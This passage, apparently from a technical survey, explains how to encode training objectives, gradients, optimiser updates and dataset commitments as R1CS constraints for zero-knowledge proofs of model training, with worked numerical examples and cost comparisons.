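Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. With labels 0 and 1, its loss is

$$\ell=-y\log\sigma(s)-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr).$$

In the derivative the logarithm cancels. For $y=1$ the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, whose derivative is $\sigma(s)-1$, and in general the error signal is

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds}=\sigma(s)-y.$$

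The exponential inside $\sigma$ remains. Garg and colleagues replace the sigmoid with three straight pieces, a shortcut they take from work on secure multi-party computation:

$$f(s)=\begin{cases}0 & s<-\tfrac12\\ s+\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\le s<\tfrac12\\ 1 & s\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Their protocol makes the comparisons inside its simulated multi-party computation. In R1CS, the simplest way to compute $f(s)$ is as $\max(0,s+\tfrac12)-\max(0,s-\tfrac12)$, which takes two sign tests of 34 constraints each.

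The approximation is crude. At $s=\tfrac12$ it gives 1, where the sigmoid is 0.622. Other replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement for $\sigma$ | Error | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Three pieces, rising from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ | at most 0.378 | 68 |
| Three pieces, rising from $-3$ to $3$ | at most 0.069 | 68 |
| Cubic $\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{4}-\tfrac{s^3}{48}$ | 0.002 at $s=1$, 0.05 at 2, 0.82 at 4 | 2, plus 64 for rescaling |
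| 16 equal pieces from $-8$ to $8$ | at most 0.012 | 578 |

The second row is the "hard sigmoid" in *Bionetta*. Moving the two corners reduces the largest error to a fifth. This adds no constraints if a later rescaling absorbs the slope of $\tfrac16$.

The cubic is very accurate near zero, but at $s=4$ it returns 0.17 instead of 0.98. Fitting the coefficients to a wider interval spreads the error more evenly, but every non-constant polynomial eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1. The cubic's low constraint count is also misleading, because cubing a number triples its fractional bits, and removing the extra bits takes about as many constraints as two sign tests. *Bionetta* avoids polynomial activations for this reason. A large field can postpone the rescaling, but a later range check then has to handle the extra bits.

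Finer piecewise functions are the most accurate, and Tan and colleagues use two, with 20 subintervals, as lower and upper bounds on the sigmoid. But each corner adds another sign test, so looking up the slopes and intercepts in a table soon becomes attractive.

### Softmax cross-entropy

A model that chooses among $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $c$:

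$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \ell=-\log p_c.$$

The logits $(2,1,0)$ have exponentials 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.408. The error signals are $p_i-y_i$, as in logistic regression, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In this example they are $(-0.335,\ 0.245,\ 0.090)$, so training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the other two.

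Exponentials of large logits soon exceed any fixed range. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so programs first subtract the maximum $M$, after which every exponential is at most 1. The prover supplies $M$ as advice. The constraints then check that each difference $d_i=M-z_i$ is in a range that starts at zero, and that

$$d_1\cdot d_2\cdots d_K=0.$$

The range checks show that no logit exceeds $M$, and the zero product shows that at least one equals $M$. In the example, the differences are $(0,1,2)$. A prover who claimed $M=3$ would get a product of $1\cdot2\cdot3=6$ instead of 0, and one who claimed $M=1$ would fail the first range check. The product takes $K-1$ constraints.

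A wrong maximum would change how the probabilities round, though not their values in exact arithmetic, and a very large $M$ would round every exponential to zero. Liang and colleagues prove only that the shift lies in the right range, without revealing it. For a proof of training, requiring the exact maximum is safer because the prover then cannot choose the shift.

The constraints can build the exponentials from the bits of the differences. Suppose the logits have eight fractional bits and the differences stay below 16. Then $d$ has 12 bits $b_0,\dots,b_{11}$, which the range check has already put into the witness, and

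$$e^{-d}=\prod_{k=0}^{11}\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-e^{-2^{k-8}}\bigr)\,b_k\Bigr).$$

Each factor is a weighted sum with public coefficients that equals 1 if the bit is 0 and a fixed constant if the bit is 1. For $d=3$, two bits are set, so the product is $e^{-3}=e^{-2}\cdot e^{-1}\approx0.135\cdot0.368\approx0.050$. If each factor has 16 fractional bits, the product of all 12 has 192 fractional bits, which still fits in the field. One rescaling at the end brings it back to 16. Each exponential takes about 200 constraints in total.

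The division comes last. Let $E_i$ be the exponentials and $S$ their sum, both with scale $2^m$. The prover supplies $p_i$ and a remainder $r_i$, and one constraint checks rounding to the nearest value:

$$2S\cdot p_i=2^{m+1}E_i+S-r_i,\qquad 0\le r_i<2S.$$

The upper limit $2S$ is private, so the constraints check the ranges of both $r_i$ and $2S-1-r_i$. With eight fractional bits, the exponentials in the example are 256, 94 and 35, and $S=385$. For the second class, the equation is $770\cdot63=48{,}128+385-3$. The three probabilities are 170, 63 and 23, and the error signals are $(-86,63,23)$, which represent $(-0.336,\ 0.246,\ 0.090)$.

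If a circuit divided $E_i$ by $S$ without first multiplying by the scale, nearly every probability would round to 0. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which describes SNARKs for gradient descent, designs its own softmax to avoid this kind of underflow. It also uses rounded division, where an earlier inference system rounded down, because training needs more precision than inference.

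In total, the error signals require about 270 constraints per class with 16-bit probabilities. That comes to 2,700 for an image classifier with ten classes, and roughly 15 million per predicted token for a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

### The value of the loss

If the trainer claims a particular loss, the constraints also have to establish a logarithm. Writing out the definition of $p_c$ gives

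$$\ell=\log S+d_c,$$

which needs only one logarithm, however many classes there are. This form is also safer than taking the logarithm of $p_c$. If the correct class is 12 below the maximum, its probability is about $6\cdot10^{-6}$, which rounds to zero with 16 fractional bits and has no logarithm. The sum gives a loss of about 12 without trouble.

The prover computes $\log S$ by ordinary means and supplies the rounded result $L$ as advice. Since $e^L$ rarely equals $S$ exactly, the constraints check that $S$ lies within half a unit of the last bit:

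$$e^{-h}\,e^{L}\le S<e^{h}\,e^{L},\qquad h=2^{-m-1}.$$

In the example, $S=385/256=1.5039$ and its logarithm is 0.4081. The nearest multiple of $1/256$ is $104/256=0.4063$. $S$ lies between the two bounds, 1.4982 and 1.5041, so the constraints accept $L=104$. They would reject 103 and 105. The factors $e^{-h}$ and $e^{h}$ are constants, so the check takes one exponential and two comparisons, or about 300 constraints.

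If the label is private, selecting $d_c$ takes another $K$ products, $\sum_i y_i d_i$. A proof of training needs neither the logarithm nor these products, because the gradient $p_i-y_i$ is a weighted sum.

### Lookup arguments

Tables reduce the work of proving exponentials. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the standard method, which is to commit in advance to a table of all valid input-output pairs, then prove that every pair in the computation appears in it.

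R1CS has no built-in way to read a table. Its matrices are public and fixed, so no constraint can refer to "the entry at position $i$" when $i$ is private. The obvious workaround uses one selector bit per entry and needs about as many constraints as the table has entries. Arranging the entries in a square needs fewer. For 1,024 entries, this method uses 32 bits to select the column, 32 to select the row and 32 products to combine the two, which makes 96 constraints. With either method, each additional read needs the same number of constraints again.

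A *lookup argument* proves all the reads together, so they share the cost of the table. Suppose the table contains $t_1,\dots,t_N$ and the witness contains values $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The prover counts how often each entry occurs and supplies these numbers $\mu_j$. If every value is in the table, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(X+z_i)=\prod_{j=1}^{N}(X+t_j)^{\mu_j}.$$

The powers on the right are awkward to encode. *Atlas* (2026), on verifiable search, credits the remedy to the cryptographer Ulrich Haböck, who took the logarithmic derivative of both sides. Products become sums, and exponents become ordinary factors:

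$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{X+z_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\mu_j}{X+t_j}.$$

If the table is $\{0,1,2,3\}$ and the values are 1, 3 and 1, then the entry 1 occurs twice and 3 occurs once. At $X=1$, the left side is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac12=\tfrac54$ and the right side is $\tfrac22+\tfrac14=\tfrac54$. If one value were 5, the left side would contain the term $1/(X+5)$, and no choice of $\mu_j$ could make the two sides equal for every $X$. Testing the identity at one random point would fail to detect this with probability at most about $(n+N)/p$.

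The random point must be chosen after the prover has fixed the values and the counts. With the values 1, 5 and 1, the left side at $X=1$ is $\tfrac76$. A prover who knew in advance that the test would use $X=1$ could make the right side $\tfrac76$ as well by setting $\mu=\tfrac73$ for the entry 1 and all other counts to zero. In a finite field $\tfrac73$ is an element like any other, and the equation does not require the counts to be small whole numbers.

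In R1CS, the prover supplies each reciprocal as advice, which one constraint checks, and each table entry adds one more constraint. A million reads from a table of 65,536 entries therefore need little more than a million constraints. For a function such as the exponential, the table has two columns, input and output. Liang and colleagues combine them with a second random number $\rho$, replacing each pair $(\text{in},\text{out})$ with $\text{in}+\rho\cdot\text{out}$, so that a false pair almost never matches a true one.

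Long inputs would need enormous tables, so Liang and colleagues split the exponent into several digits, look up the exponential of each digit in its own small table and multiply the results, much as the formula for $e^{-d}$ does with bits. *NanoZK* stores 1,024 points of the exponential between $-8$ and 0 and interpolates between neighbours, which keeps the error below $2.5\cdot10^{-5}$. *Atlas* describes cq, a lookup argument that uses polynomial commitments instead of R1CS. It computes the table's side of the identity beforehand, so the prover's work for each proof grows only with the number of reads.

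Tables also replace bit-by-bit range checks. One read from a table of all integers from 0 to $2^{16}-1$ checks 16 bits. With this table and a 12-bit table of exponentials, the softmax error signals need about ten constraints per class instead of 270. The two tables add about 70,000 constraints, so they reduce the total only once a proof covers about 270 classes across all examples, such as 27 examples with ten classes each.

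### UltraGroth

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) notes that early proofs for neural networks used R1CS with Groth16, where the computations were less efficient to express. It instead uses Halo2, a Plonk-style system with built-in lookups. Groth16 lacks these because they need a random number chosen after part of the witness is fixed. Its prover commits to the entire witness in a single message, so no part of the witness can depend on such a number. The prover could get one by hashing the values inside the circuit, but according to *Bionetta*, this would take an overwhelming number of constraints.

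UltraGroth, the proof system of *Bionetta*, splits the witness in two. The prover first commits to the lookup values, which must include the counts for the reason above, and hashes this commitment outside the circuit to get the random point. The prover then fills in the reciprocals and the rest of the witness and completes the proof. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the circuit used the same point. A Groth16 proof has three group elements, and the main work in checking it is computing three pairings. UltraGroth increases both numbers to four. Its setup still involves secrets, as in Groth16.

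*Bionetta* reports these results for inference on a desktop processor:

| Network | Nonlinear steps | Constraints, Groth16 | Constraints, UltraGroth | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 10 | 5,900 | 66,700 | 0.27 s → 0.73 s |
| Model 1 | 100 | 29,000 | 68,400 | 0.12 s → 0.57 s |
| Model 6 | 6,000 | 1.56 million | 187,700 | 4.72 s → 1.79 s |
| ResNet18 | – | 12.01 million | 1.03 million | about 180 s → 6.27 s |

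The small networks get slower because the table outweighs everything else. Model 6 has one-eighth as many constraints but is only 2.6 times as fast. The 180-second figure for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is an estimate because the developers could not compile that circuit. It looks high, since 12 million constraints would take about 36 seconds at the speed measured for Model 6.

Proofs of training would gain less. *Bionetta* requires public weights. If the weights were private, a single pass through Model 6 would add about 2 million multiplications to each column. The saving would then shrink from a factor of eight to about 1.6, because lookups don't reduce the number of multiplications.

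### Regularisation, masks and preferences

Other training objectives reuse the same parts. L2 regularisation adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ that discourages large weights. Computing the penalty takes one product per weight. Its gradient, $\lambda w$, is a weighted sum when $\lambda$ is public, so the gradient adds no constraints if the update already includes a rescaling. Garg and colleagues leave the penalty out of their protocol but note that adding it requires no other changes.

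Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In the formulation of Liang and colleagues, the loss for a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is a masked sum over its tokens,

$$\ell=\sum_{k=2}^{n} m_k\,\ell_k,\qquad \ell_k=-\log p_\theta(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}),$$

where the mask $m_k$ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not. In pre-training every token after the first counts. In fine-tuning on instructions, the mask is 0 for the user's prompt and 1 for the response. The loss is thus a sum of softmax cross-entropies. A public mask is free. A private one takes a constraint to show that each $m_k$ is 0 or 1, and further products to apply it to the error signals. The specification must also say how the mask follows from the data, or a trainer could quietly exclude inconvenient passages by masking them. Averaging over the tokens that count, as many programs do, adds a division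 by a private number.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$. A frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, provides the point of comparison. With a positive constant $\beta$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(h),\qquad h=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right).$$

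Suppose the model assigns log-probabilities of $-12$ to the preferred answer and $-14$ to the rejected one, and the frozen copy assigns $-12.5$ and $-13$. With $\beta=0.1$, $h$ is $0.1\cdot(0.5+1)=0.15$ and the loss is 0.621.

For every token of the preferred answer, the error signals are the usual $p_i-y_i$ multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$, here 0.046. For the rejected answer they have the opposite sign. This common factor depends on $h$, which is computed from logarithms, so DPO is an exception to the rule that training can leave the logarithm out. Only the outer logarithm, applied to $\sigma(h)$, drops out. A proof still has to establish $\log S$ for every token of both answers, even if nobody claims a loss value. It also has to cover the frozen copy, but the prover can compute that copy's log-probabilities once and reuse them whenever the pair comes up again.

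Liang and colleagues point out that this kind of preference training leaves the network unchanged and replaces only the scalar computed from one or two passes through it. In their proofs of a finished model's loss, the output head takes only 0.1 to 1.5% of the proving time.

### When an approximation changes the objective

Approximating the reported loss makes the claimed value slightly inaccurate but does not affect training, while approximating the error signal changes what the model learns.

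With a single score, it is possible to say exactly how. Gradient descent with an error signal $f(s)-y$ minimises whatever function has that derivative. For the three-piece sigmoid of Garg and colleagues and $y=1$, this function is

$$\tilde\ell(s)=\begin{cases}-s & s<-\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12\bigl(s-\tfrac12\bigr)^2 & -\tfrac12\le s<\tfrac12\\ 0 & s\ge\tfrac12,\end{cases}$$

a hinge loss with a rounded corner. The proof then certifies something closer to a support vector machine than to logistic regression. An example with a score above $\tfrac12$ no longer affects the weights, whereas the logistic loss would still push its score higher. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they train with a modified algorithm and cite earlier work in which such changes hardly affected accuracy. That is plausible for yes-or-no decisions, which depend only on the sign of the score. A lender who reads $\sigma(s)$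 as a probability of repayment has more reason to worry, because training stops raising a good customer's score at a point where the sigmoid shows only 62%.

The same replacement in DPO would set the factor $\sigma(-h)$ to zero once $h$ reached $\tfrac12$, so the model would learn nothing more from that pair.

With three or more classes, an approximate exponential generally produces error signals that are not the gradient of any function, because their cross-derivatives no longer match. The mismatch is tiny if the lookup table for the exponential is precise. *NanoZK* replaced the softmax in the language model GPT-2 small and measured a change of less than $10^{-4}$ in the average loss per token. However, it measured this during inference, not training, and its softmax covers at most 256 inputs.

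The table in *NanoZK* treats every input below $-8$ as $-8$, where the exponential is 0.00034. This adds at most 0.09 to the sum of exponentials with 256 inputs, but it can add almost 17 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The right token would then get a probability of only 5.6%, and its error signal would stay near $-0.94$, however far its logit rose above the others. A table that returns zero below its range avoids this problem.

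Precision matters for the same reason. An untrained model gives each of 50,000 tokens a probability of about 0.00002. With 16 fractional bits, that is 1.3 units, which rounds to 1, so the probabilities add up to 0.76 instead of 1. The error signals, which should sum to zero, then push the logits up on average. Eight more fractional bits would bring the sum of the probabilities to within about 0.2% of 1.

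## Writing gradients and weight updates as constraints

The error signal is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output. The rest of a training step uses it to compute a gradient for each weight and then updates the weights. For linear regression, this takes so few multiplications that all the constraints fit in a short table.

### One complete step

Take the weights $w=(0.5,-0.25)$, one example $x=(1,2)$ with target $y=1$, and the learning rate $\eta=1/8$. With the loss $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, where the one half cancels the 2 in the derivative, the step is

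$$
\begin{aligned}
s &= 0.5\cdot 1-0.25\cdot 2=0,\\
e &= s-y=-1,\\
g &= e\,x=(-1,-2),\\
w' &= w-\tfrac18\,g=(0.625,\;0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The new weights predict 0.625 for the same example, so the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.07.

At a scale of 16, the inputs become $w=(8,-4)$, $x=(16,32)$ and $y=16$. The prover supplies the first product $q$, the error $e$, the new weights $w_1'$ and $w_2'$, and three remainders. Four constraints connect them:

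| Constraint | With the numbers |
|---|---|
| $w_1\cdot x_1=q$ | $8\cdot16=128$ |
| $w_2\cdot x_2=16e+r_0-8+16y-q$ | $-4\cdot32=-256+8-8+256-128$ |
| $e\cdot x_1=128(w_1-w_1')+64-r_1$ | $-16\cdot16=-256+64-64$ |
| $e\cdot x_2=128(w_2-w_2')+64-r_2$ | $-16\cdot32=-512+64-64$ |

The constraint for $w_2\cdot x_2$ completes the prediction, subtracts the target and rescales the result. The 8 makes the rescaling round to the nearest value. In the last two rows, the gradient $e\,x_k$ has a scale of 256. Dividing it by 16 restores the scale to 16 and dividing it by 8 applies the learning rate, so a single division by 128 does both. The gradient doesn't need its own variable. The new weights are 10 and 0, which stand for 0.625 and 0.

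The range checks take far more constraints than the arithmetic. Suppose every number is a signed 8-bit integer, which covers values from $-8$ to just under 8:

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| Remainder $r_0$, from 0 to 15 | 4 |
| Remainders $r_1$ and $r_2$, from 0 to 127 | 14 |
| Error $e$ | 8 |
| New weights $w_1'$ and $w_2'$ | 16 |

That makes 42 constraints for ranges and 4 for products, or 46 in total. The old weights need no check because the previous step checked them, and a single proof over the committed dataset can cover $x$ and $y$. Leaving out any of these checks would make the proof unsound. Without the check on $r_1$, for example, a prover could claim a new first weight of 6.25.

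With 1,024 features and 32-bit numbers that have 16 fractional bits, a training step on one example takes about 54,000 constraints, nearly all of them for rounding the new weights. Each weight needs this rounding only once per batch, because the gradients of all the examples can be added up first. A batch of 64 takes about 193,000 constraints, or 3,000 per example.

Lookups also take longer to prove at higher precision, because the rounding table grows with the scale. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, proving one step of gradient descent on one image took 47.5 seconds with 12 fractional bits and 328.3 seconds with 15.

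### Backpropagation through a layer

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function. Let each column of $A$ hold the layer's input for one example in the batch. Then

$$Z=WA,\qquad O=\mathrm{ReLU}(Z).$$

Backpropagation starts from $G_O$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which comes from the layer above. Let $b$ be 1 wherever $Z\ge0$ and 0 elsewhere. The gradients for the rest of the layer are

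$$G_Z=b\circ G_O,\qquad G_W=G_Z\,A^{\top},\qquad G_A=W^{\top}G_Z.$$

$G_W$ updates the layer's weights, and $G_A$ passes to the layer below. Each layer thus needs three matrix products, one each for the forward pass, the weight gradient and the input gradient. The lowest layer needs only the first two, because training does not update the input data.

A small example shows all three:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\9\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad O=\begin{pmatrix}0\\9\end{pmatrix}.$$

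If the gradient from above is $G_O=(4,-2)^\top$, the sign bits remove its first entry and leave $G_Z=(0,-2)^\top$. The other two gradients are

$$G_W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-4&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_A=\begin{pmatrix}-8\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The circuit's designer works out the derivatives beforehand, and the constraints check that the numbers in the witness satisfy the resulting equations. The prover can compute those numbers with any software, in any order. If the designer gets a derivative wrong, the proof will still verify, but for a different training algorithm.

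The forward and backward passes of ReLU use the same sign bits. Rescaling an entry of $Z$ already writes $q + 2^{31}$ as 32 bits, where $q$ is the quotient. As with the hinge loss, the top bit gives the sign of $q$, so it can serve as $b$. ReLU then needs one more constraint to compute $b\cdot q$, and its backward pass needs another to multiply $b$ by the gradient. The gradient still needs its own rescaling.

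*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves training with these equations and the same 32-bit number format. Earlier work on verifiable training often avoided the sign test by replacing ReLU with a square or another polynomial, which changes the network. Sharing the sign bits between the forward and backward passes also matters for soundness, because if the backward pass had separate bits, a prover could set some of them to zero to stop the network from learning from chosen examples.

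### Matrix products

The product of two $n\times n$ matrices has $n^2$ entries, each a sum of $n$ products. The additions need no constraints of their own, but each multiplication needs one, for a total of $n^3$. For $n=512$ that is 134 million constraints. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, trained on batches of 512, needs three such matrix products per step, or 403 million constraints.

Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can avoid some of these constraints by freezing $W$ and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The frozen $W$ needs no weight gradient, but $G_A$ must still be computed through it. At rank 8, six small products of about 2 million constraints each replace the 134 million for $G_W$, leaving 281 million in total. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA's forward pass, backward pass and weight update for language models.

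A much larger saving comes from checking the product instead of computing it. Suppose the prover claims that $P=MN$. Rūsiņš Freivalds's method picks a random vector $v$ and checks

$$M(Nv)=Pv.$$

This takes three products of a matrix with a vector, each with $n^2$ multiplications. For $n=512$ the total is $3n^2$, or about 786,000 constraints instead of 134 million. For example, let

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad N=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

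Then $Nv=(11,15)$, and both sides of the check are $(41,93)$. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the right-hand side would be $(41,94)$ and the check would fail.

A wrong product passes the check with probability at most $1/p$. If $P\ne MN$, the difference $E=P-MN$ has a row $(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n)$ with some entry $\epsilon_j\neq0$, and the check can succeed only if $\sum_k\epsilon_k v_k=0$. Whatever the other entries of $v$ are, exactly one of the $p$ possible values of $v_j$ makes this sum zero.

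The argument assumes that $E$ does not depend on $v$. A prover who knew that $v$ would be $(1,1)$ could replace the first row of $P$ with $(20,21)$, which would pass because it has the same sum as $(19,22)$. With $v$ known, each 512-entry row of a weight gradient would have to satisfy only one equation. The prover must therefore commit to all three matrices before anyone chooses $v$. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies the same rule by making an untrusted machine fix the products it computes before the system derives the random vectors.

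In a non-interactive proof, the prover can derive $v$ by hashing the commitment. This poses the same problem for Groth16 as lookup arguments do, and UltraGroth's two-part witness solves it in both cases.

Freivalds originally used a random vector of zeros and ones. According to *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), this works over any ring, but each test can miss a false product with probability up to 1/2, so many repetitions are needed. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a version that builds the vector from powers of one random number, $v=(r,r^2,\dots,r^n)$. Each row of the check is then a polynomial in $r$ of degree at most $n$, so the error probability rises to $n/p$. This is still negligible in a 254-bit field, but with $n=512$ and a 31-bit prime it is about 1 in 4 million, which is too high for a proof that a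 dishonest prover can retry in private.

The method saves nothing for a single example. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating language-model inference, points out that checking a matrix-vector product this way takes as much work as computing it. With a $512\times512$ weight matrix and a batch of 64, the method reduces the forward product from 16.8 million constraints to 328,000. With a batch of one, the product takes about 262,000 constraints with or without the method.

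Once the matrix products are this cheap, rounding becomes the largest cost. For one step of the 512-by-512 layer with a batch of 512, the counts are roughly as follows:

| | Products written out | Freivalds, ranges bit by bit | Freivalds, ranges by lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three matrix products | 403 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Rounding and range checks | 41 million | 41 million | 3.5 million |
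| ReLU in both directions | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Total | 444 million | 44 million | 6.4 million |

Using lookups but still writing out the matrix products would leave about 407 million constraints. Systems built for deep networks, including *VeriLoRA* and the one by Sun and colleagues, prove these products with sumcheck instead.

### Momentum and Adam

Plain gradient descent uses only the latest gradient. Momentum keeps a running total $u$ of past gradients and moves the weights along it:

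$$u'=\mu u+g,\qquad w'=w-\eta u'.$$

When $\mu$ and $\eta$ are public constants, both equations are weighted sums, so only rescaling $u'$ adds constraints. It adds about 48 per weight, which roughly doubles the number of constraints in the update.

Many training runs change the learning rate as they go. Writing the rate into the matrices as a constant means that steps with different rates need different circuits. Making $\eta$ a public input lets every step use the same circuit, but $\eta u'$ is then a product of two variables and takes one more constraint per weight.

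Adam, the usual choice for language models, also keeps a running average of the squared gradients and gives each weight its own step size. With public constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, it computes for each weight

$$
\begin{aligned}
m'&=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g, & \hat m&=\frac{m'}{1-\beta_1^t},\\
a'&=\beta_2 a+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2, & \hat a&=\frac{a'}{1-\beta_2^t},
\end{aligned}
\qquad
w'=w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat a}+\varepsilon}.
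$$

The step number $t$ is public, so $\hat m$ and $\hat a$ are just $m'$ and $a'$ multiplied by known constants. Squaring the gradient takes one constraint, which leaves the square root and the division to encode. Both $m$ and $a$ start at zero, so in the first step $\hat m=g$ and $\hat a=g^2$, and each weight moves by exactly $\eta$, ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$. In the worked example, Adam would give $(0.625,-0.125)$ instead of $(0.625,0)$.

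The prover supplies the square root $h$ as advice, and the constraints check that it is the right one after rounding down:

$$h^2\le \hat a<(h+1)^2.$$

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this check for a normalisation step in language models. In R1CS, one constraint sets $h\cdot h=\hat a-d$, and range checks show that both $d$ and $2h-d$ are non-negative. If $\hat a$ is 1,000, the root is 31 and $d=39$, which is below the limit of $2h=62$. A claimed root of 30 would give $d=100$, above its limit of 60, and a claimed root of 32 would make $d$ negative. Taking a square root halves the number of fractional bits, so the root of a value with 32 fractional bits has 16 and needs no rescaling.

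Provers can use this shortcut because they know all the values. In secure multi-party computation, where several parties compute on data that none of them can see, nobody can supply the root. *Adam in Private* (2021) therefore computes the inverse square root of a number $x$ inside the protocol by repeating Newton's step

$$y_{k+1}=\frac{y_k\,(3-x\,y_k^2)}{2},$$

after first scaling $x$ into the interval from $\tfrac12$ to 1 so that it converges quickly. Each repetition needs several multiplications and roundings.

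The division by $\sqrt{\hat a}+\varepsilon$ works like the one in softmax, except that the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero with 16 fractional bits. The denominator is then zero for any weight that has never received a gradient, and an honest prover cannot satisfy the constraints, because they require a non-negative remainder smaller than the denominator. A looser check without the remainder would accept any quotient. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* avoids a zero under its square root by setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 in integer units. In Adam with 16 fractional bits, that would make $\varepsilon$ about $1.5\cdot10^{-5}$, which is large enough to slow learning for weights with smaller gradients.

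The squares need more precision as well. A gradient of $10^{-4}$ has a square of $10^{-8}$, which adds only $10^{-11}$ to the average with the common choice $\beta_2=0.999$. Recording that increment takes at least 36 fractional bits. With bit-by-bit range checks, Adam needs about 400 constraints per weight, compared with about 50 for plain gradient descent.

### Selecting batches from a committed dataset

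The constraints also have to show that the examples in each batch come from the committed dataset, commonly by using a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To show that a record is in the dataset, the prover supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the constraints recompute the root. The binary digits of the record's position determine whether each neighbour belongs on the left or the right, so the constraints also show which record it is.

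The choice of hash function greatly affects the size of the circuit. SHA-256, the standard choice elsewhere, mixes individual bits, and each exclusive-or of two private bits requires a constraint. Its mixing functions alone use about 14,000 constraints for every 512-bit block. *Sisu* (2024), which describes proofs for the Ethereum blockchain, uses a SHA-256 circuit of about 50,000 gates, so the 32 hashes in one Merkle path require 1.6 million gates.

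Poseidon, a hash function designed for arithmetic circuits, works directly on field elements. It raises them to a fixed power and mixes them with weighted sums, which are free in R1CS. *Arion* (2023), which proposes a competing hash function, gives the number of constraints as

$$k\,(n\,r_f+r_p),$$

where $k$ is the number of constraints for one power, $n$ the number of field elements in the hash's internal state, $r_f$ the number of rounds that raise all of them to the power, and $r_p$ the number that raise only one. The fifth power takes three constraints: one each for $x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^5$. With three elements, 8 full rounds and 57 partial ones, a common choice for hashing two values into one, the total is 243. In *Benchmarking ZK-Friendly Hash Functions and SNARK Proving Systems for EVM-compatible Blockchains* (2024), Groth16 proved 127 Poseidon hashes within 4.5 seconds.

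The position adds few constraints to this. In the circuits of *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), converting a position into a path takes one constraint per level, and one more per level can put the two hashes in order.

Even with Poseidon, hashing can take more constraints than training. Garg and colleagues' experiments use a dataset of 262,144 records, so its Merkle tree has 18 levels and verifying a path takes about 4,400 constraints. Seven 32-bit features fit into one field element, so hashing a record's 1,024 features takes 74 Poseidon calls, or about 18,000 constraints. The packed elements determine the features only if each feature is in range, and checking this with lookups takes another 2,000 constraints. The total is about 24,000 per example, eight times the 3,000 for the linear regression step. With SHA-256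 it would be well over a million. For a deep network, training takes more constraints than hashing, because the matrix products and rounding grow much faster than the data.

A circuit that covers a full pass over the data can hash every record once and rebuild the whole Merkle tree instead of checking a separate path for each record. Above the leaves, this takes about one hash per record instead of 18.

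*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) also uses Poseidon. It writes two claims as R1CS for Spartan: that a model was trained on a committed dataset, and that a deleted record is not in that dataset. Poseidon has to work in the same field as the proof system, so the paper's implementation includes a version for Spartan's elliptic curve.

If the constraints checked only that each record belongs to the dataset, the trainer could still choose which records to use and how often. The specification therefore has to fix an order, and the constraints check each record's position against it. In *Trustless Audits*, the trainer commits to every example separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order. A public source of random bits then determines the training order, so the trainer cannot pick an order that steers the model. Without such a source, the trainer can derive the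 order by hashing the Merkle root, which is fixed once the data are fixed.

### A small prototype in Circom

Farooqi, Ghazi and Anwar, in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Simple Models*, built two small circuits in Circom, a programming language for R1CS, and proved them with Groth16 on an ordinary workstation. One performs a step of mini-batch gradient descent for a linear model with one feature. The other is a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, with one hidden layer and ReLU:

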